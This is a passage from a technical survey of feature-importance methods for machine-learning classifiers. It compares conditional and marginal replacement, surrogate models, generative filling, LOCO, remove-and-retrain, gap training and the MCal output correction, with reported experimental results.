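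Real classifiers are not optimal, so the link to the outcome is only approximate. Covert and colleagues show that a related result holds for any classifier. If the tester penalises $F(x_S)$ for departing from the classifier's output on the full input, rather than from the actual outcome, the scores measure how much information the features carry about that output.

### Finding similar cases

The simplest way to estimate a conditional average is to look up people who match the applicant exactly on the kept features. Frye and colleagues could do this with ten yes-or-no answers, but with exact incomes and account balances there may be no match. The tester also needs a different conditional distribution for each of the $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features.

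Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, look for similar cases instead of identical ones. In their example, hospitals with more surgical complications have higher death rates, but only because they treat sicker patients. Among equally ill patients, the complication rate provides little or no further information about mortality.

Conditional permutation importance adapts Breiman's permutation importance. Each tree in a forest splits the cases at certain thresholds, such as a credit history of ten years. To test age, the method collects the thresholds that a tree uses for features correlated with age, and cuts the whole dataset at each one to form a grid. It then shuffles ages only among people in the same cell and measures how much that tree's accuracy falls. The importance of age is the average fall over all the trees. The method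 assumes that people in the same cell are similar enough for their ages to be interchangeable.

In a simulation with twelve features, the first four correlated strongly with one another, and the rest were independent. Ordinary shuffling greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated features. Shuffling within cells gave the two most influential correlated features about the same scores as two independent features with equally large weights in the formula that generated the data. However, a correlated feature with no weight in that formula still scored higher than independent features with no weight. That higher score may accurately describe the forest, because the trees often used that feature in place of the influential ones.

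Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed estimators for single predictions. One of them keeps the applicant's own $x_S$ and borrows the withheld values from other people, but gives more weight to people who resemble the applicant:

$$F(x_S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f\big(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

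$D_k$ is the distance between the applicant and person $k$ on the kept features, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. If $\sigma$ is very small, only a few people count and the average is unreliable. If it is very large, everyone counts equally and the method becomes marginal replacement. In practice, the two rules are the ends of a scale, and the tester has to choose a point on it by setting $\sigma$.

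Another estimator assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. Suppose the average applicant is 45 with a credit history of 20 years, the standard deviations are 15 and 10 years, and the correlation is 0.8. For someone with a thirty-year history, the model draws ages around

$$45 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{15}{10} \times (30 - 20) = 57,$$

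with a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 9$ years. Most of these ages are reasonable, but about 16% are below 48, so the estimator still produces some impossible applicants.

A Gaussian copula relaxes the Gaussian assumption by keeping the real distribution of each column and using the Gaussian model only for how the columns vary together. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) later used vine copulas, which can represent more complicated dependence.

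Aas and colleagues (2019) found that no estimator was best on all their simulated data. The Gaussian model did best on Gaussian data, while borrowing values from similar people did best when the data formed two separate clusters. In a test with ten skewed features, the average error in the Shapley values was 1.18 with marginal replacement, 0.38 with the Gaussian model, 0.31 with values borrowed from similar people, and 0.20 with a combination of the last two methods.

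These errors measure the distance from the exact conditional values, which defenders of marginal replacement don't want to estimate. Janzing and colleagues' experiment has the opposite weakness, since it tests conditional replacement against a target that its defenders don't want to estimate. The comparison between the conditional estimators is more useful because they all have the same target.

The choice of replacement method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues fitted a model of mortgage default to 28 measures of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features was estimated to lower the predicted risk the most under marginal replacement and to raise it the most under the combined estimator.

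### Training a second model to fill the gap

A surrogate model can estimate the conditional average without generating any replacement values. The tester hides random subsets of features behind a special value that never occurs in the data and trains a second model $g$ to predict the original classifier's output from what remains. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big].$$

Training the surrogate doesn't change the original classifier $f$. The average minimizes expected squared error, so a perfect surrogate would return exactly $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

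Frye and colleagues compared this approach with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They trained another network to estimate those numbers from an incomplete case, so that the autoencoder could produce complete, plausible versions of it. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) describes a related design in which one autoencoder handles all $2^d$ subsets.

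Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest achievable mean squared error on the drug survey, which was 0.0436. Marginal replacement had an error of 0.0634, the autoencoder 0.0536 and the surrogate 0.0441. The autoencoder closed about half of the gap between marginal replacement and the lowest achievable error, and the surrogate closed nearly all of it. On pictures of handwritten digits, the autoencoder's error was more than twice the surrogate's.

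The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many queries. But it has to be retrained for every classifier, whereas one autoencoder can work for all the classifiers fitted to the same data. The surrogate also returns only a number, so the tester can't check whether the replacement values are plausible.

### Generated pictures and words

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative network to fill in missing parts of photographs. The method looks for the smallest region that lets the classifier still give the right label when the generative network repaints everything else. The paper compares the results with those from simpler fillings, such as the average colour, a blur or random noise.

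The results on 50,000 photographs were mixed. One measure crops each picture to a box around the chosen region and gives lower (better) scores to small boxes that the classifier still labels confidently. The generative network scored −0.02, against 0.73 or more for the three simple fillings. But when Chang and colleagues used the regions to locate the object, the generative network was wrong 57% of the time, compared with 53% for filling with the average colour and 47% for always drawing a box in the middle of the picture. They argue that a method that looks for the smallest sufficient region shouldn't be expected to outline the whole object.

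*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) added a similar network to three existing methods. All three improved on measures of object location, deletion and saliency, and their explanations became less sensitive to the methods' settings.

In a text, a language model can propose words for a gap. The tester runs the classifier on the sentence with each proposed word and averages the outputs, weighting each one by the probability that the language model gives the word:

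$$F(x_S) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_S)\, f(x_S, w).$$

Filling the gap with words from a language model gives the classifier ordinary sentences instead of a mask symbol that may never have appeared in its training data. This assumes that the language model's probabilities suit the kind of text being tested. A model trained mainly on news articles may propose words that are unlikely in a film review.

### Restricted permutations

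In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) return to shuffling columns and propose three ways to keep the altered cases close to the real ones.

The first method builds on a suggestion by Fisher and colleagues. It uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal distribution, predicts the feature under test from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors among the cases. It then adds the shuffled errors to the predictions and converts the results back to the original scale, which keeps every value within the range of the data. If a Gaussian copula describes the features, the altered cases provably follow the same distribution as the originals.

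The second applies the same conversion to a bell-shaped scale, then uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations between them. The third divides a feature's range into narrow intervals. For each case, it moves the feature only to the two ends of the interval containing its value and measures the difference in output.

Borgonovo and colleagues tested these methods with a formula that Giles Hooker and colleagues had devised to expose the faults of ordinary shuffling. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten features, each ranging from 0 to 1, plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each have weight 1. Features 1 and 2 are either independent or have a correlation of 0.9.

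For a model that reproduces this formula, the correct score for a feature under conditional replacement is $2\beta^2$ times the variance that remains in the feature once the others are known, where $\beta$ is the feature's weight. If the features are independent, features 1 and 2 should each score $2 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 0.1667$. If they have a correlation of 0.9, each largely determines the other, and the correct score falls to 0.0332.

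Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network to 2,000 simulated cases and repeated the experiment 50 times. In the correlated version, ordinary shuffling left the scores of features 1 and 2 near 0.1667 for the linear model and the neural network, and raised them for the forest. The first two of the new methods came close to the correct scores for the linear model and the neural network but varied more for the forest. Both versions of the third method failed, one by giving scores and a ranking far from the correct ones, and the other by treating features 1 and 2 as if they were independent.

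They also tried the methods on 506 records of Boston house prices. The results were most extreme for a linear regression with interactions between features. Ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large plots as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. The first new method reduced this to 0.72, while knockoffs reduced it only to 54. For a house with a predicted price of 6 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP's marginal version gave the tax rate a score of 448, and one of the queries behind that score returned a price of −1,000. The forest and the neural network were much less prone to such outputs, so the danger depends heavily on the kind of model.

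The house-price results are good evidence that impossible inputs can ruin a test. The simulation is weaker evidence for the new methods. Borgonovo and colleagues generated the correlation with a Gaussian copula, the condition under which their proofs hold. They also defined the correct score as the conditional one. But for someone asking how the formula responds to its inputs, ordinary shuffling is right to give features 1 and 3 near-equal scores, because they have the same weight.

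Strobl and colleagues would agree with that person. They counted it a success when correlated and independent features with equally large weights got similar scores. By Borgonovo and colleagues' standard, the correlated ones should have scored much lower. Both groups recommend conditional importance but disagree about what a correct score would look like.

### When the replacement restores what was removed

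A good replacement has to fit its surroundings, and the better it fits, the more it may resemble the original. If a tester covers a Pomeranian's face and a generative network fills the gap based on the dog's body, the network may well paint another Pomeranian's face. The probability of "pomeranian" then stays high, even if the classifier depends entirely on faces. Similarly, if the tester removes the last word of the review "The plot is dull and the acting is terrible", a language model will probably suggest "bad" or "wooden", and the classifier's score will hardly change.

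Chang and colleagues found evidence that generative networks restore lost content. They hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and filled them in by several methods. The classifier gave the correct label a higher probability after generative filling than after any of the simpler methods. The researchers regard this as a sign of quality, since removing random pixels shouldn't remove the object. But restoring content is a problem when the hidden region is the one under test, because the test is meant to remove that content.

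Filling the gap this way can also make a heat map ambiguous. In one of their examples, the method highlights part of the net around a fish, and they conclude that the net is relevant to the classifier's prediction. The map might look the same if the classifier ignored nets but the generative network tended to paint a fish wherever there was a net.

A defender can answer that if the dog's body already determines its face, the face adds no information, and a score near zero is correct. The tester can also hide a larger region, so that too little remains to reconstruct the dog. Shapley values do something similar, because many of the subsets they average over leave out both the body and the face. But Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which part of the picture their network was using, and none of this answers that question.

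*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises existing generative fillings for constraining the picture too strongly and uses knockoffs to fill in pixels instead. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only be as good as its generative network, and expect it to improve as these networks do. Better networks should bring the estimate closer to the true conditional average, but they will also get better at restoring what the tester removed.

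### Features that others can replace

Correlated columns cause the same problem in tables. If a table contains both age and year of birth, age gets a leave-one-out score of zero even when it is the only feature the classifier uses.

Shapley values are less extreme because they divide the credit. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, for a case where every feature equals 1 and has an average of 0. If the features are independent, their scores are 1, 2 and 3. As the correlation between the second and third grows, their scores move closer together, and with perfect correlation each would get 2.5. Some of the credit can also go to a feature that the model never uses. In a synthetic example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), such a feature ranked first for more than 30% of cases.

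One remedy is to report correlated features together. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 features in their mortgage data into 12 groups by how strongly they correlated, and added up the Shapley values within each group. A group may be among the most important even if none of its members would be on its own. This works well for age and year of birth, but is less helpful to an auditor who needs to separate sex from the ability to lift heavy weights.

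Defenders of conditional replacement also argue that a low score for a correlated feature is correct, because it shows that the information is available elsewhere. Researchers who use random forests have similarly debated whether the higher scores from ordinary shuffling are a bias. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* concludes that this depends on the application. In genetics, the higher scores can be useful because correlated markers may help locate the variant that matters. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter about random forest terminology, calls the behaviour of ordinary shuffling "not outright wrong" and admits that the name "conditional variable importance" may mislead.

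Frye and colleagues question whether it matters which features a model reads. If the other features determine an applicant's sex, a programmer can replace every use of the sex column with a formula based on those features. The new model never reads the column but makes the same decisions about every real applicant. Marginal replacement would give sex a score of zero in the new model, while conditional replacement would give it the same score in both models.

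They tried something close to this with a neural network that predicted income from census data. They trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex column, and the resulting network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

This reply is strong when the concern is a model's decisions about its present population, but weaker if the population might change. Two models can agree about every current applicant because two features always go together, and then disagree once those features no longer do. A conditional test based on the old records would not reveal this difference, because it never runs the models on the cases where they disagree.

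## Changing the model so that it can handle a missing feature

A replacement value signals that a feature is missing only if the classifier has learned to treat it that way. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour in every photograph of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. A network trained on the original photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered test pictures correctly, down from 76.68% on intact ones. A new network trained on altered pictures got 63.53% right. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, so missing information can't explain why the first network failed.

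Researchers have tried three ways to make a model handle missing features. They train a new model for each removal, train a single model on inputs with random gaps, or keep the original model and fit a small correction to its outputs. Each method changes something about the model, so the result may no longer describe the original classifier.

### Refitting without one feature

Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, for models that predict a number. The tester splits the data at random and fits a model $\hat\mu$ to one half. Then the tester deletes column $j$ and runs the same fitting procedure on the same half to get a second model, $\hat\mu_{-j}$. For each case in the other half, the excess error is

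$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|.$$

Suppose a bank loses \$1,000 on a loan. The full model predicted a loss of \$900, and the model without credit history predicted \$700. Their errors are \$100 and \$300, so the excess error is \$200. The importance of credit history is the average excess error over all the held-out cases, and a standard confidence interval shows how precise that average is. Lei and colleagues suggest using the median when a few very large errors might dominate the average.

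The method doesn't require either model to be correct. In one simulation with 1,000 cases and six features, only three features affected the outcome, and two of those did so over just half of their range. Lei and colleagues calculated an interval for the excess error in each case. For the three relevant features, many intervals lay entirely above zero, and these were at the values where the feature mattered. For the other three, every interval contained zero.

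*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the population version of LOCO as a generalisation, up to scaling, of $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains. If both models are the best possible and the loss is squared error, the score simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

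where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. The right-hand side is how much the best prediction still varies among people who match on every other feature. For the ten-feature formula that Borgonovo and colleagues used, this is exactly half the score that they count as correct under conditional replacement.

The equation also shows why redundant features all score near zero, as they do under conditional replacement. Once the year of birth is known, for example, age can't change the best prediction. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticises LOCO for measuring what each variable adds and missing the value of the group.

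*Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that one can leave out several columns at once, but the tester has to know which columns belong together. The paper also notes that if a procedure first selects a limited number of features, deleting one column can change the rest of the selection, so the models trained with and without that column may have few features in common.

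LOCO measures how much worse predictions would be if the bank stopped collecting a feature and refitted its model. A score of zero for age is correct by this measure, because the bank could drop that question from its form without making predictions worse. It would still be a mistake to drop both age and year of birth.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues instead used retraining to find out which importance maps were accurate. An importance map scores every pixel of a picture by how much it matters to a network, and many methods produce such maps. The researchers' test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

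They first trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, and used it to make a map scoring the pixels in every training and test picture. In each picture they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at five levels from 10% to 90%. They then trained five networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and averaged their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A good map should identify the pixels that carry the most information, so removing them should lower accuracy sharply. As controls, they removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by a simple edge detector. Neither method depends on the network.

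They tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on two smaller collections, one of food and one of birds. Three widely used methods did worse than random removal at every level on all three collections: the plain gradient (how steeply the output changes with each pixel), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 maps made from noisy copies of the picture, didn't help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

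Hooker and colleagues also use simulated data to argue for retraining. In this data, only four of 16 features carry the signal. They ranked the other 12 as the most important, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing them quickly lowered accuracy, as if the ranking had been a good one. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began to remove the informative features.

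The formula behind the data suggests a different reading. Each case is

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is zero for the twelve uninformative features. The large noise term $\eta$ affects all 16 features. The twelve reveal nothing about $z$ by themselves, but they do reveal $\eta$, which a linear model can subtract from the other four to expose $z$. The original model therefore had good reason to use them, and the test without retraining was right that it relied on them. A retrained model can cancel much of the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another, so it can do without the twelve. The two tests disagree because one measures this model's reliance and the other measures what a new model would need.

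### Why good maps can score worse than random

It would be surprising if maps calculated from a network's own gradients were less informative than random guesses. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the result on three other image collections and traced much of it to negative scores, which mark pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the pixels with negative scores stay in the picture.

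Suppose a network treats stripes as strong evidence for "zebra" and weaker evidence for "tiger". In pictures of zebras, the stripes get high scores and ROAR removes them. In pictures of tigers, the stripes may get negative scores, since they make "zebra" more likely, and ROAR leaves them in. In the altered pictures, anything with stripes is a tiger. The new network learns this and does well, so the map gets a poor score even though it described the original network correctly. Cai and colleagues prove that this kind of removal makes such shared features more informative.

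Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores avoids this problem. The explanation fits a result in the original study, where the three basic maps did slightly better than random once they were squared, which also removes the sign.

Another remedy is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so that a good map preserves accuracy. Under this test, Cai and colleagues found that integrated gradients consistently beat the other two methods they tried on the three small collections. They count this in the test's favour because integrated gradients should do best in theory, but that is weak support, since a test is meant to check such predictions. When they applied a version that needed less computation to a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did hardly better than random. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and found that it barely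 distinguished between the methods.

Retraining can also give the network a new clue. If a map marks each whole object, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole with the object's outline, which the new network can learn to recognise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant called ROAD, by Rong and colleagues, which fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to hide its shape.

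### The advantage of blurry maps

ROAR also gives some maps better scores for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing random scattered pixels from bird photographs with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method used any information about a network, but the accuracies after retraining were very different.

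| Share of picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a removed rectangle may cover a whole object, such as a bird. ROAR treats lower accuracy after retraining as a better score, so it favours any attribution map whose high values are clustered.

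Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several methods and ran ROAR again. By the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about its source, so blurring a map without using the network can't add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons on three image collections, and another smoothing filter lowered it in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Among the unprocessed maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

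They also give an example in which an uninformative map gets a better score. A picture has two pixels, and the label is the value of the first. Some networks use the first pixel and others use the second, and an accurate map gives the higher score to the pixel its network uses. If someone alters every map so that it gives the first pixel the higher score, the maps no longer reveal anything about the networks. The ROAR score still improves, because removing the top-scoring pixel now always removes the information that determines the label.

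A defender of ROAR could answer that blurring a noisy map may bring out information that was already there, much as averaging several noisy measurements does. Some of the improvement in the 81 comparisons could therefore be genuine. This argument doesn't apply to the rectangles, which contained no information about a network. Song and colleagues suggest reporting how smooth each map is alongside its ROAR score, and not ranking methods by ROAR alone.

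### Training one model on inputs with random gaps

Training a new network for every map and every level of removal takes a lot of computation and gives no information about individual predictions. A method that needs less computation is to train the classifier once on both complete and incomplete inputs, so that inputs with missing features are already part of its training data before the test.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, begin by criticising the usual argument for retraining. Hooker and colleagues had argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction.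 A model familiar with the altered input would be a different model, trained on different data.

They also object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests each word's influence by replacing it with a mask symbol and comparing the two predictions. The training data never included that symbol, so the model's prediction for it depends mostly on the designer's choices and the model's random initial weights. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys something other than what people think it conveys.

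Counterfactual Training prepares a classifier for missing words by adding an incomplete copy of every text in each training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The added copies reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

To see how strange different kinds of gap are to a model, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They compared five ways to remove a word:

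- replacing it with the mask symbol
- setting its internal representation to zero
- cutting it out so that the text becomes shorter
- blocking the model's attention to it
- averaging over words proposed by a language model

For ordinary models, the mask symbol and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. Averaging over proposed words, the text version of conditional replacement, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. An ordinary word can lower accuracy by reversing a sentence's meaning, so this gap doesn't prove that the filled-in sentences were less like the model's training data.

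Counterfactual Training improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the four replacement methods tested with it. Those four did not include averaging over proposed words, which took too much computation to use in training. If a conclusion no longer depends on how the tester represents a missing word, removal tests have one less major source of disagreement.

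Training a model on text with missing words also changed the measured quality of its explanations. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when only the supposedly important words remain, so lower scores are better. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search could find small sets of words that left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, for a score of −1.5. The same search scored 15.4 on the model trained with missing words. Hase and colleagues think ordinary models look easier to explain because unfamiliar inputs can push their confidence to extremes. On this view, the few words seemed sufficient partly because of how the model handles unfamiliar text.

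A model trained on inputs with missing words would, if it learned its task perfectly, return the true probability of each label given the remaining words. Conditional replacement gives the same result for an optimal classifier, so the two approaches share a weakness: the model learns to infer a missing feature from the others. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that random initial weights may still influence the explanations after this training.

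### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Someone who can't retrain a classifier may still be able to adjust its outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Covering parts of the scan away from the tumour changes the network's answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. If such errors mostly go in one direction, a simple correction could undo them.

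To measure missingness bias, they compare how often the classifier chooses each label with and without gaps. Let $q_c$ be the share of complete inputs that it assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ the share after someone removes features at random. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_c q'_c \log \frac{q'_c}{q_c}.$$

The divergence is zero if the classifier assigns the same share of complete and incomplete inputs to each class. If it labels half of the complete scans "healthy", but 80% of the incomplete ones, the divergence is $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4$, or about 0.19. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced this measure and also proposed dropping image patches from a transformer instead of painting over them.

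The measure stays at zero if equal numbers of scans wrongly switch from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor". It can also be above zero when the classifier responds correctly to the loss of information. Suppose 70% of applicants repay their loans. A classifier that knows nothing about an applicant should always predict repayment, so the share of predicted defaults falls to zero, and the measure counts this shift as bias.

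The correction, called MCal, takes the classifier's raw scores $z = f(x')$ for an incomplete input $x'$ and returns

$$R_\theta(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. With four classes this takes only 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues choose them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(R_\theta(f(x')),\ \mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big)\big].$$

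$\mathrm{Class}(f(x))$ is the label that the classifier gives to the complete input, so the correction is fitted to reproduce the classifier's own decision, not the true answer. The fitting problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and fitting takes seconds. Because the bias depends on the share of features missing, the recommendation is to fit a separate correction for each share.

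MCal was tested on eight medical datasets. The first three in the table contain images, the next two exam questions, and the last three tables of measurements. The classifiers were a vision transformer, the language model Llama 3.1 8B and the decision-tree program XGBoost. "Other filling" means replacing image patches with the average colour, cutting out words, or filling in column averages. "Built-in" means using a model's own way of ignoring missing inputs. "Gap training" means training the classifier further on inputs missing half their features on average.

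| Dataset | No correction | Other filling | Built-in | Gap training | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
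| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

On the brain scans, gap training left less than a tenth as much bias as MCal. MCal did better on the other two sets of images, leaving about a third as much bias as gap training on the chest X-rays and a fifth as much on the breast tissue. On MedQA, gap training left slightly more bias than no correction, and on MedMCQA it reduced the bias only a little, while MCal nearly eliminated the bias on both. The two methods left almost the same amount of bias on PhysioNet. MCal left about 1/300 as much as gap training on Breast Cancer and about half as much on cardiotocography. On those last two datasets, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values more than doubled the bias.

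MCal had an advantage in this comparison because it used a separate correction for each share of missing features, whereas a single gap-trained model had to handle every share. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction typically does worse than retraining.

Explanations of the brain-scan classifier from LIME and SHAP also had better sufficiency scores after the correction. This is weaker evidence that the explanations improved than it seems. MCal learns to give incomplete inputs the same label as complete ones, and sufficiency scores are better when a model stays confident in that label with features missing. The scores would therefore probably have improved somewhat even if LIME and SHAP had selected no better features.

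Decker, Tresp and Buettner describe a related method, ReCalX, in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. It adjusts a classifier's confidence on altered inputs to match its accuracy. Neither ReCalX nor MCal requires retraining, but MCal needs the raw scores, which aren't available for some commercial language models.

### Is it still the same model?

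The main objection to all of these procedures is that they replace the classifier they were meant to test. How serious this is depends on the procedure. Suppose a bank's records contain both age and year of birth, and its classifier uses only age.

LOCO gives age a score of zero because the refitted model uses year of birth instead. That score is wrong as a description of the bank's current classifier. Fairness scores that compare retrained models have the same problem.

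Hooker and colleagues admit that ROAR's new networks differ from the network that produced the maps, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. That would follow if networks used all the information available to them. Cai and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee this, so a new network can use a pixel that the original ignored. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for image explanations, concludes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. That helps someone studying the data, but it can't show which pixels decided a particular prediction.

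Cai and colleagues try to stay closer to the original model by retraining only the network's last layer on the altered pictures. That layer can combine the earlier layers' outputs in new ways, but it can't detect anything those layers miss. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

Gap training would probably change the bank's classifier too. Because age is sometimes missing during training, the classifier learns to use year of birth instead, and removing age then has little effect. If the bank makes its decisions with this new classifier, the objection fails, because the model being tested is the one that scores applicants. Hase and colleagues intend their method to be used this way. But if the bank has already turned someone down with the old classifier, testing a gap-trained version can't explain that decision.

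Of these methods, MCal keeps the most of the original classifier. The frozen classifier still can't use year of birth, so when the tester replaces every applicant's age with the average, everyone gets the same raw scores. MCal's correction then gives everyone the same output, so the test still shows that the classifier relied on age.

However, using separate corrections for different amounts of missing data creates a new problem. If the classifier doesn't use year of birth, removing it leaves the raw scores unchanged. But the input now has a gap, so MCal applies a different correction and the output may change. The test could then wrongly indicate that the classifier depends on year of birth. A single correction for all inputs would avoid this, since the same raw scores would always give the same output, but it would remove less of the bias.

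## How far unusual inputs distort the result

Retraining a model or correcting its outputs is worthwhile only if unusual inputs seriously distort the simpler tests. Supporters of the three approaches disagree about whether they do. The question has no general answer, because the same kind of alteration badly distorts some models' outputs and hardly affects others, but a tester can estimate the distortion in a particular model.

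### Correlated columns in a simulation

The standard evidence for tables is a simulation by Giles Hooker and colleagues. It uses the ten-feature formula on which Borgonovo and colleagues later tested restricted shuffling:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9. Each run generates 2,000 cases, fits a model, shuffles one column at a time and ranks the features by how much the loss rises. The results are averages over 50 runs.

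The first five features have the same weight, so a test of how the outcome responds to each should score them equally. It did with linear models, but with random forests and neural networks, features 1 and 2, which are correlated with each other, scored higher than features 3, 4 and 5.

Linear models escape the problem for a simple reason. Shuffling replaces a case's value $x_j$ with another case's value $x'_j$, which changes the output by $\beta_j(x'_j - x_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight. If the model has learned the formula, the average loss rises by

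$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta_j^2 (X_j - X'_j)^2\big] = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

For a weight of 1, the score is 0.1667, the same as for independent features. No other feature appears in the expression for the score, so correlation can't affect it. The linear model still makes predictions for impossible cases, but it follows the same straight line there, and in this simulation that line is correct everywhere.

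### How trees and networks extrapolate

Extrapolation means predicting outside the region the training data cover, and how it works depends on the kind of model. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts for each case the average outcome of the training cases in its leaf.

Suppose a medical table has columns for sex and pregnancy, and shuffling creates some pregnant men. One tree splits the patients by sex and then divides the women by pregnancy. Another splits them by pregnancy first and then divides everyone who isn't pregnant by sex. Both trees sort real patients into the same three groups, so they make the same predictions for those patients. But the first tree puts a pregnant man with the men, and the second puts him with the pregnant women, so his prediction depends on the order of the splits.

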